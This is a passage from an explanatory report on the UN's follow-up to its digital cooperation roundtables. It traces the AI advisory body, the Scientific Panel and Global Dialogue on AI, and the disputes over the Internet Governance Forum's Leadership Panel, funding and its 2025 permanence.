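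The wait seems to have ended because heads of government took up AI in the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The UN announced the advisory body's members a week before the UK's AI Safety Summit. UNESCO had moved faster. Its member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021, based on work that Guterres had cited in the Roadmap as a model of inclusiveness.

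The body he formed had 39 members, who served in a personal capacity, whereas the Roadmap had promised seats for states, companies and institutions. The UN's *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* shows that many of them still had strong ties to governments and industry. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, who had been Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google's parent company. Omar Sultan Al Olama was the United Arab Emirates' minister of state for AI, Latifa Al-Abdulkarim sat in Saudi Arabia's Shura Council, and Estela Aranha advised Brazil's justice minister.

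Guterres had used the same formula for the Panel in 2018. It lets members speak without instructions from their capitals, and no foreign ministry has to clear the text, but governments have no duty to defend the result. If Brazil itself had held a seat, other countries could have asked it to stand by the body's conclusions, whereas an adviser to one of its ministers could agree to them without committing Brazil to anything.

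Some members of the advisory body had ties to organisations in the roundtable. Mira Murati was then OpenAI's chief technology officer, Natasha Crampton worked for Microsoft, and Jaan Tallinn had co-founded both the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The AI governance field was small enough that this overlap could have arisen without any influence from the roundtable, and there is no sign that the roundtable's membership list guided the selection.

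The advisory body issued its interim report in December 2023, two months after it was formed, according to *AI Global Governance* (Canales, McDonald and Barber, 2024), a human rights assessment of governance mechanisms. The assessment also notes that the body's members cited existing institutions as examples of global cooperation. Canales and her colleagues wrote it for two civil society groups, one of which, Global Partners Digital, had been a key constituent in three of the other roundtables.

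The final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, followed in September 2024. It found that seven countries belonged to all seven of the prominent non-UN AI governance initiatives it examined, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none. This quantified the problem of representation that Guterres had described four years earlier. The report recommended an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an AI standards exchange, a network and a fund to build capacity, a data framework, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

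The standards exchange came closer than anything in the Roadmap to the audits the Panel had proposed. It would keep a register of standards for measuring and evaluating AI systems, and identify where new ones were needed. Auditors could use the register, but the advisory body did not propose that the UN carry out audits itself.

### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

In the Global Digital Compact, member states agreed to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both closely resemble proposals in *Governing AI for Humanity*. But the final report came out only days before states adopted the Compact, which they had negotiated for months, so it is unlikely to have been the main source. The interim report, available since the previous December, is a more likely source. Guterres's staff were supporting the advisory body and the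 Compact at the same time, so ideas could have passed between them in either direction.

The connection between the Compact and the two new bodies is much better documented. *Leading Global Artificial Intelligence Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (Narayanan and Danish, 2026) describes both bodies as means of carrying out the Compact. Two steps between the AI roundtable and the Global Dialogue are therefore well supported, the one from the Roadmap's proposal to the advisory body and the one from the Compact to the new bodies. The evidence that the advisory body may have influenced the Compact is mainly timing and resemblance.

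The question of whether states should be members came up again in 2025, when governments negotiated the details. A draft of 19 March described the Scientific Panel's task as independent, evidence-based assessment of AI's "opportunities, risks, capabilities, and impacts". In response, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a paper from an AI governance group at Oxford, suggested an advisory council of 40 member states, an expert committee of 15 to 20 people and four specialist working groups. The aim was to combine scientific credibility with political legitimacy. In August 2025 the General Assembly settled on 40 experts serving in a personal capacity, so states were again not members.

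The Scientific Panel's co-chairs are Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. When they briefed member states, the person introducing them contrasted how "bureaucratic and slow" the UN could be with the speed of AI, according to a UN transcript.

The first Global Dialogue took place over two days in July 2026. According to a UN description of the planned format, a member state and a non-government participant would chair each thematic discussion together. Members of the Scientific Panel could open a session with short presentations, followed by governments and others who had signed up in advance to speak. This format is fairly close to the "diverse forum" for exchanging views that Guterres had wanted the advisory body to provide.

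Some of recommendation 3C's substance also returned. The planned themes included accountability and "robust human oversight" of AI systems. On the second day, participants spent almost three hours on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, in a session recorded in the UN's *Thematic discussion 3*, but they had no power to certify a system or order an audit. The General Assembly had also limited the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue to non-military uses of AI, which puts autonomous weapons, the most contentious part of the recommendation, outside their scope.

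The two bodies work together. According to a UN transcript, one speaker at the Global Dialogue said participants there were discussing the Scientific Panel's report. The speaker cited its finding that there are concrete steps towards more inclusive AI governance, but each needs sustained investment in member states' capacity.

The co-chairs reported four areas of emerging agreement in their summary, published in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. One was that countries need to build capacity, not merely gain access to AI. Another was that gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from the technology.

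Developing countries have gained more of a voice since 2020. Narayanan and Danish argue that India's AI Impact Summit in 2026 showed how these countries' priorities could enter global discussions, but they also call for more coherence among the international processes on AI. Guterres described much the same lack of coherence when he counted 160 sets of principles. The UN has since added two AI institutions of its own.

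Funding remains the largest gap. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, argued in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) that developing countries are not truly included if they can obtain AI but lack the skills and institutions to use it. It asked for digital skills programmes, especially for young people, and for help with AI's unequal effects on workers. It also wanted the Compact's initiatives to come with financing and measurable progress. Guterres had attached neither to the advisory body he proposed in 2020.

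## The roundtable on the architecture of digital cooperation, December 2019 to 2026

The architecture roundtable dealt with where governments, companies and civil society should discuss digital policy, and who should turn their discussions into rules. Its champions, Germany, the United Arab Emirates and the Special Adviser's office, recommended a stronger Internet Governance Forum (IGF). Member states made the forum permanent in 2025, but many of the champions' more specific ideas had made little visible progress by then. The sharpest dispute was over a high-level body to lead the IGF.

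### Three models

The Panel asked Guterres to consult on new mechanisms and noted in recommendation 5A that he might appoint a Technology Envoy. Its members had not agreed on a single design for digital cooperation, so they sketched three, which EuroDIG reproduced in *Three possible architectures for global digital cooperation*.

None of the three models would have created a body with the power to make law. They differed in who would choose the issues and write the proposals, for instance if a government found that no rule covered the personal data held by a bankrupt app company.

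Under IGF Plus, it could take the problem to a Policy Incubator, a new unit of the existing forum. The unit would check whether current rules covered the case. If they didn't, it would form a group of interested parties to draft a proposal, which governments or other authorities could adopt or ignore. An Advisory Group appointed by the Secretary-General would pick the forum's main issues each year. A Cooperation Accelerator would bring together organisations working on the same issue, and an Observatory and Help Desk would follow trends and pass on requests for advice.

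Under distributed co-governance, officials, companies, engineers and campaigners could form their own network without the IGF and write a voluntary norm on bankrupt companies' data, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force writes technical standards. Permanent support platforms would provide resources without interfering in the content, and a loose "network of networks" would hold an annual forum. Any government could then base a law on the norm. The Panel warned that the expert communities already working in this way were fairly homogeneous.

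The digital commons architecture borrowed from the way states govern the sea and outer space. A data problem, for example, would go to a "track" on data led by a UN agency, an industry or academic consortium, or a multi-stakeholder forum. The track would try out solutions and report to an annual meeting, which would offer guidance but make no rules. A small UN secretariat would coordinate the tracks, and companies might pay membership fees.

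IGF Plus was the clear favourite from the start. Few speakers discussed the other models at the IGF's Berlin session in November 2019, according to the IGF (2019) session report, and EuroDIG's European consultation had found no support for the digital commons model. The IGF already had a UN mandate, a secretariat and a network of 114 national, regional and youth forums. Improving it would take less negotiation than creating a new institution, especially since some larger countries had resisted the whole recommendation.

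The choice of venues also favoured IGF Plus. Berlin and the next big consultation, in Geneva, were both IGF meetings. EuroDIG's *News on the Follow up Process on Digital Cooperation* records that the national and regional IGFs ran a survey in spring 2020 that focused on IGF Plus alone. Most of the people consulted there already valued the forum, so their preference is weaker evidence of what governments and companies outside it wanted.

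### The consultations and the Options Paper

The roundtable first met on 19 December 2019. Anriette Esterhuysen, chair of the Multistakeholder Advisory Group (MAG), which plans the IGF's annual meeting, convened a three-hour consultation in Geneva on 14 January 2020. The organisers invited every country's mission to the UN in Geneva. The IGF's *Consultation on the follow-up on the UN Secretary-General's High-Level Panel* (2020) lists MAG members from the US Department of Commerce and China's mission among the participants, although neither government was in any of the eight roundtables.

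The champions had planned workshops at conferences in Ghana, the United States and Costa Rica, among other places, but the pandemic forced them to move most of their work online. The annex to *Options for the Future of Global Digital Cooperation* (2020), by the governments of Germany and the United Arab Emirates, lists three online roundtables with the key constituents and four in-person discussions, alongside other meetings. The two governments consulted member states of the African Telecommunications Union and the Arab League. They also held online sessions linked to regional conferences with the African Union Commission and the UN's economic commission for Latin America and the Caribbean. The organisation Missions Publiques ran a worldwide online discussion with participants from more than 80 countries. The consultation also received more than 30 written contributions, many summarising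 other consultations.

The champions said they had reached more than 100 countries in total. Their draft of 20 July 2020 separates proposals with "wide support" from "alternative proposals". It doesn't include the number of participants or how many supported each idea, so readers have to trust the champions' judgement about how much support each proposal had.

The proposals with wide support included:

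- a small high-level leadership group for the IGF, in addition to the MAG;
- the Cooperation Accelerator, and liaison officers to connect the IGF with other organisations;
- policy recommendations, and reports setting out where participants agreed and disagreed;
- more resources and a clear mandate for the IGF's existing working groups, in place of a new Policy Incubator;
- an observatory and a help desk that would refer questions to existing sources of advice;
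- travel funds for participants from the Global South, professional fundraising, and larger contributions from companies that profit from the internet.

The champions also proposed a "sandbox" in which the IGF could test new ways of drafting recommendations, possibly using elements of distributed co-governance.

They presented the final Options Paper to Guterres on 3 September 2020. A few changes from the July draft suggest where they had met resistance. The draft said the IGF would propose "soft law or norm-building instruments", but the final wording was "non-binding policy recommendations", as quoted by a MAG working group in the IGF's *Response to the paper on "Options for the Future of Digital Cooperation"* (2020). The champions also added that the leadership group would be "part of the IGF". More UN funding, an alternative proposal in July, was no longer under consideration because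 stakeholders did not support it, according to Carvell's *EuroDIG update on Recommendation 5A/B* (2020).

The decision on funding left the plan dependent on donations. Germany had promised €1 million over three years. But the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of civil society groups and a key constituent of the roundtable, called voluntary funding "woefully insufficient" even for the existing IGF. APC doubted that IGF Plus could succeed without a radically different approach to funding.

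By September the Roadmap had been out for three months, and in it Guterres had already backed seven IGF reforms. Six of them have close counterparts in the Geneva discussion of January 2020:

- an agenda with fewer issues;
- high-level and parliamentary tracks;
- stronger links with national and regional forums;
- better use of the work done between annual meetings;
- more secure funding;
- greater visibility, including a stronger "corporate identity", a phrase found in both documents.

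The consultations therefore probably influenced the Roadmap, although the Options Paper came too late to do so. Guterres's remaining reform was a "strategic and empowered" high-level body. Participants in Geneva had wanted the MAG to keep strategic control of the IGF's programme, with no new bodies for that purpose. The champions noted in July that their leadership group "would correspond" to the body in the Roadmap, so they may have been following Guterres on this point.

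### The dispute over the high-level body

Guterres wanted the new body to address urgent issues, coordinate follow-up to IGF discussions, and pass proposals from the forum to organisations that could act on them. The MAG working group developed three options: a separate body of about 25 people, a leadership group of five or six people inside the MAG, and a two-tier structure containing both. The group could not agree which to recommend.

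The IGF produced good discussions, but the champions found that these "rarely find their way into the policy making process", and few people disputed this. Over the years the MAG had become mainly a programme committee, with little time or money for anything else. Supporters of the Leadership Panel argued that a few senior people could concentrate on urgent issues and speak directly to their counterparts in governments, companies and international organisations. On a mailing list thread titled *Seeking roll back of the IGF Leadership Panel*, one supporter argued that the IGF had no formal or informal link to the new negotiations among governments. He hoped diplomats would take ideas from the forum into those talks and report back.

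A critic on the same thread asked what an IGF leader would do after being introduced as one at an important global meeting. The question was fair because the IGF does not negotiate common positions that a leader could present.

The strongest opposition came from the Just Net Coalition, a network of civil society groups, which sent Guterres an open letter on 8 March 2021. More than 170 groups backed the letter, according to IT for Change's *Over 170 Civil Society Groups Worldwide Oppose Plans*. The letter, published in Brave New Europe's *Civil Society Groups Oppose Plans for a Big Tech Dominated Body*, makes two main arguments.

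The signatories' first objection was to corporate influence. They feared "a Big Tech led body for Global Governance of Big Tech". Nominees of companies and governments would sit on the proposed body as equals while governments were trying to regulate the largest technology companies. The body would depend heavily on private money, and the signatories said the leading proposal linked a seat to financial support.

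The other argument is about the mandate. The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which the UN held in 2003 and 2005, had set up two separate processes: the IGF, for discussion among all parties, and "enhanced cooperation", for governments to develop public policy on the internet. Governments had never agreed on how to organise enhanced cooperation. The signatories expected the new body to fill that gap without any intergovernmental decision and to become the main source of global digital policy.

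UN officials had answered some of this two weeks earlier, at a consultation with 226 participants. In direct reply to the worry about duplication, Yu Ping Chan of the Technology Envoy's office said that the body would be part of the IGF and would not replace the MAG, according to the IGF's *Open Consultation on the Proposed Multi-stakeholder High-Level Body* (2021). But she said more discussion was needed on how far the body should take the IGF's conclusions to other organisations, which was the central issue in the argument about the mandate.

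The body could not have made binding decisions, so the prediction that it would run global digital policy seems exaggerated. The critics had a stronger argument about its power to choose which ideas to put before ministers. Hundreds of people speak at an IGF meeting, and they disagree, so whoever makes that choice has real influence, even without a vote. Some participants in the February consultation objected to the body because it would "translate and prioritise" what others had said.

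Many groups took positions between these two. In EuroDIG's online discussion in March 2021, participants broadly supported the body's purpose but wanted it closely tied to the MAG, with transparent nominations. APC thought an empowered body could bring discussion and decision-making closer together, but warned of a "top-down approach" and asked for clear lines of accountability. In a joint letter of 23 March, APC (2021) and 15 other signatories, including Access Now and the Internet Society, opposed any separate structure outside the IGF. They asked the UN to weigh the costs and benefits first, since lack of resources was one of the forum's main problems, and said the body should not take decisions on behalf of the IGF community.

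The UN's online questionnaire drew 84 replies. According to the IGF's *Consultations on Paragraph 93(a) of the Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (2021), governments, civil society and technical experts were each divided, and the most popular option was to create the body inside the MAG. The private sector also preferred this option and was the only group that came close to a common view. Several businesses suggested eight members at "senior working level", two from each sector, which was far from the council of powerful chief executives that the open letter's signatories feared. Some respondents suggested that members could contribute money, but not as a condition of a seat or in return for any advantage.

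### The Leadership Panel and the Technology Envoy

Guterres chose a separate body, the IGF Leadership Panel, and appointed its first members in August 2022 after an open call for nominations. The panel was to have ten members: two officials of ministerial rank or higher, six "CEO-level" people from business, civil society and the technical community, and two prominent individuals. Its size and mix of members followed the Options Paper, but a different arrangement had received the most support in the questionnaire.

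The Internet Governance Project, a group of academic researchers, complained of "increasing stratification and governmental domination" in the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), where everyone was supposed to take part as equals. The Just Net Coalition had objected to companies and governments having equal seats. Guterres could not have satisfied both groups, because the Project saw equal footing as the IGF's main virtue and the Coalition saw it as the way companies gained power.

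Global Issues' *UN chief appoints inaugural Internet Governance Forum Leadership Panel* (2022) describes the Leadership Panel's remit as addressing strategic and urgent issues and highlighting the IGF's discussions and possible follow-up. The panel's plans for 2024 included video testimonials, social media and appearances at UN events. It has not become a global policymaker, and these activities are closer to promotion than to the follow-up that supporters had wanted.

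The best example of a route to decision-makers came in July 2025, as governments prepared to review the results of WSIS. The IGF Leadership Panel and MAG (2025) jointly asked negotiators to restore earlier wording on the "full involvement" of companies, civil society and technical experts in internet governance. The two bodies cooperated, at least on this occasion, although critics had predicted they would compete.

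The proposal for a Technology Envoy was much less controversial. Carvell found that every respondent to the 2019 European consultation welcomed it. Guterres promised in the Roadmap to appoint an Envoy in 2021 to advise the UN's leaders and act as a first point of contact on technology. The champions wanted the Envoy to work closely with the IGF and persuade governments to take the forum more seriously.

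Guterres appointed Hochschild as Envoy in January 2021, but by 22 February Maria Francesca Spatolisano, an Assistant Secretary-General, was running the office as officer in charge. The UN therefore held the consultations on the high-level body without Hochschild, who had coordinated the roundtables. Amandeep Singh Gill became Envoy in 2022, and by 2025 he was also Under-Secretary-General for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

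The champions had also proposed attaching the IGF's secretariat to the Secretary-General's office, but this does not appear to have happened. The UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs still had a leading role in 2026, when its head, Li Junhua, suggested themes for that year's IGF.

### The Global Digital Compact and the 2025 review

The Global Digital Compact of September 2024 is the nearest equivalent to the "Global Commitment for Digital Cooperation" that the Panel had wanted for the UN's anniversary in 2020. It came four years late. The Panel had imagined a broad consultation leading to shared values and a new architecture, but governments negotiated the Compact's text, though the UN took submissions from companies and civil society.

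The negotiations reopened the argument about who should govern. Technical experts and internet pioneers warned in an open letter that the draft could lead to "more centralized governance". The Global Digital Justice Forum, an alliance of civil society groups, defended the Compact in *Why the people of the world need a Global Digital Compact*. In its submission, the alliance had urged the UN to reject the "equal footing" model and recognise governments' legitimate role in making digital policy.

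The final Compact recognises the IGF as the main multi-stakeholder platform for discussing internet governance. But member states did not put the forum at the centre of all digital cooperation, as the roundtable had proposed. They created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance for annual discussions of AI, although EuroDIG had asked European stakeholders whether the IGF could hold these discussions. The Canadian official David Fairchild told an IGF session on the Compact that the forum was under threat and needed a stronger mandate, according to Digital Watch's *WS #143 From WSIS to GDC*. Other speakers saw it as a good place to follow up on the Compact.

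Governments created the IGF for a limited period and renewed it in 2010 and 2015. It became a permanent UN forum on 17 December 2025, when the General Assembly adopted the outcome of that year's review by consensus, according to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*. The next high-level review is due in 2035. In making the IGF permanent, member states went further than the roundtable, whose champions had not asked for this in their July 2020 draft.

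In 2020 Carvell had set a harder test for IGF Plus than permanence. He wrote that by the 2025 review it should have secure political and financial support and produce results that decision-makers respect and carry out. Some reforms had gone ahead. The 2021 meeting had high-level and parliamentary tracks, and the MAG reported two new policy networks, on the environment and on internet access. But there is no sign of a Cooperation Accelerator or an observatory on the scale the Panel had described.

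The old disagreement about the forum's results also continued. Global Partners Digital's *Stakeholder Positions on IGF in WSIS20* (2025) compared views six months before the review ended. The European Union, Australia and the Leadership Panel wanted more concrete results, while ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, and the Internet Society wanted the forum to avoid prescribing policy. Money was also still a problem, and members of the Leadership Panel were calling for sustainable funding that same month.

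The IGF will hold its first annual meeting as a permanent forum in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December 2026.
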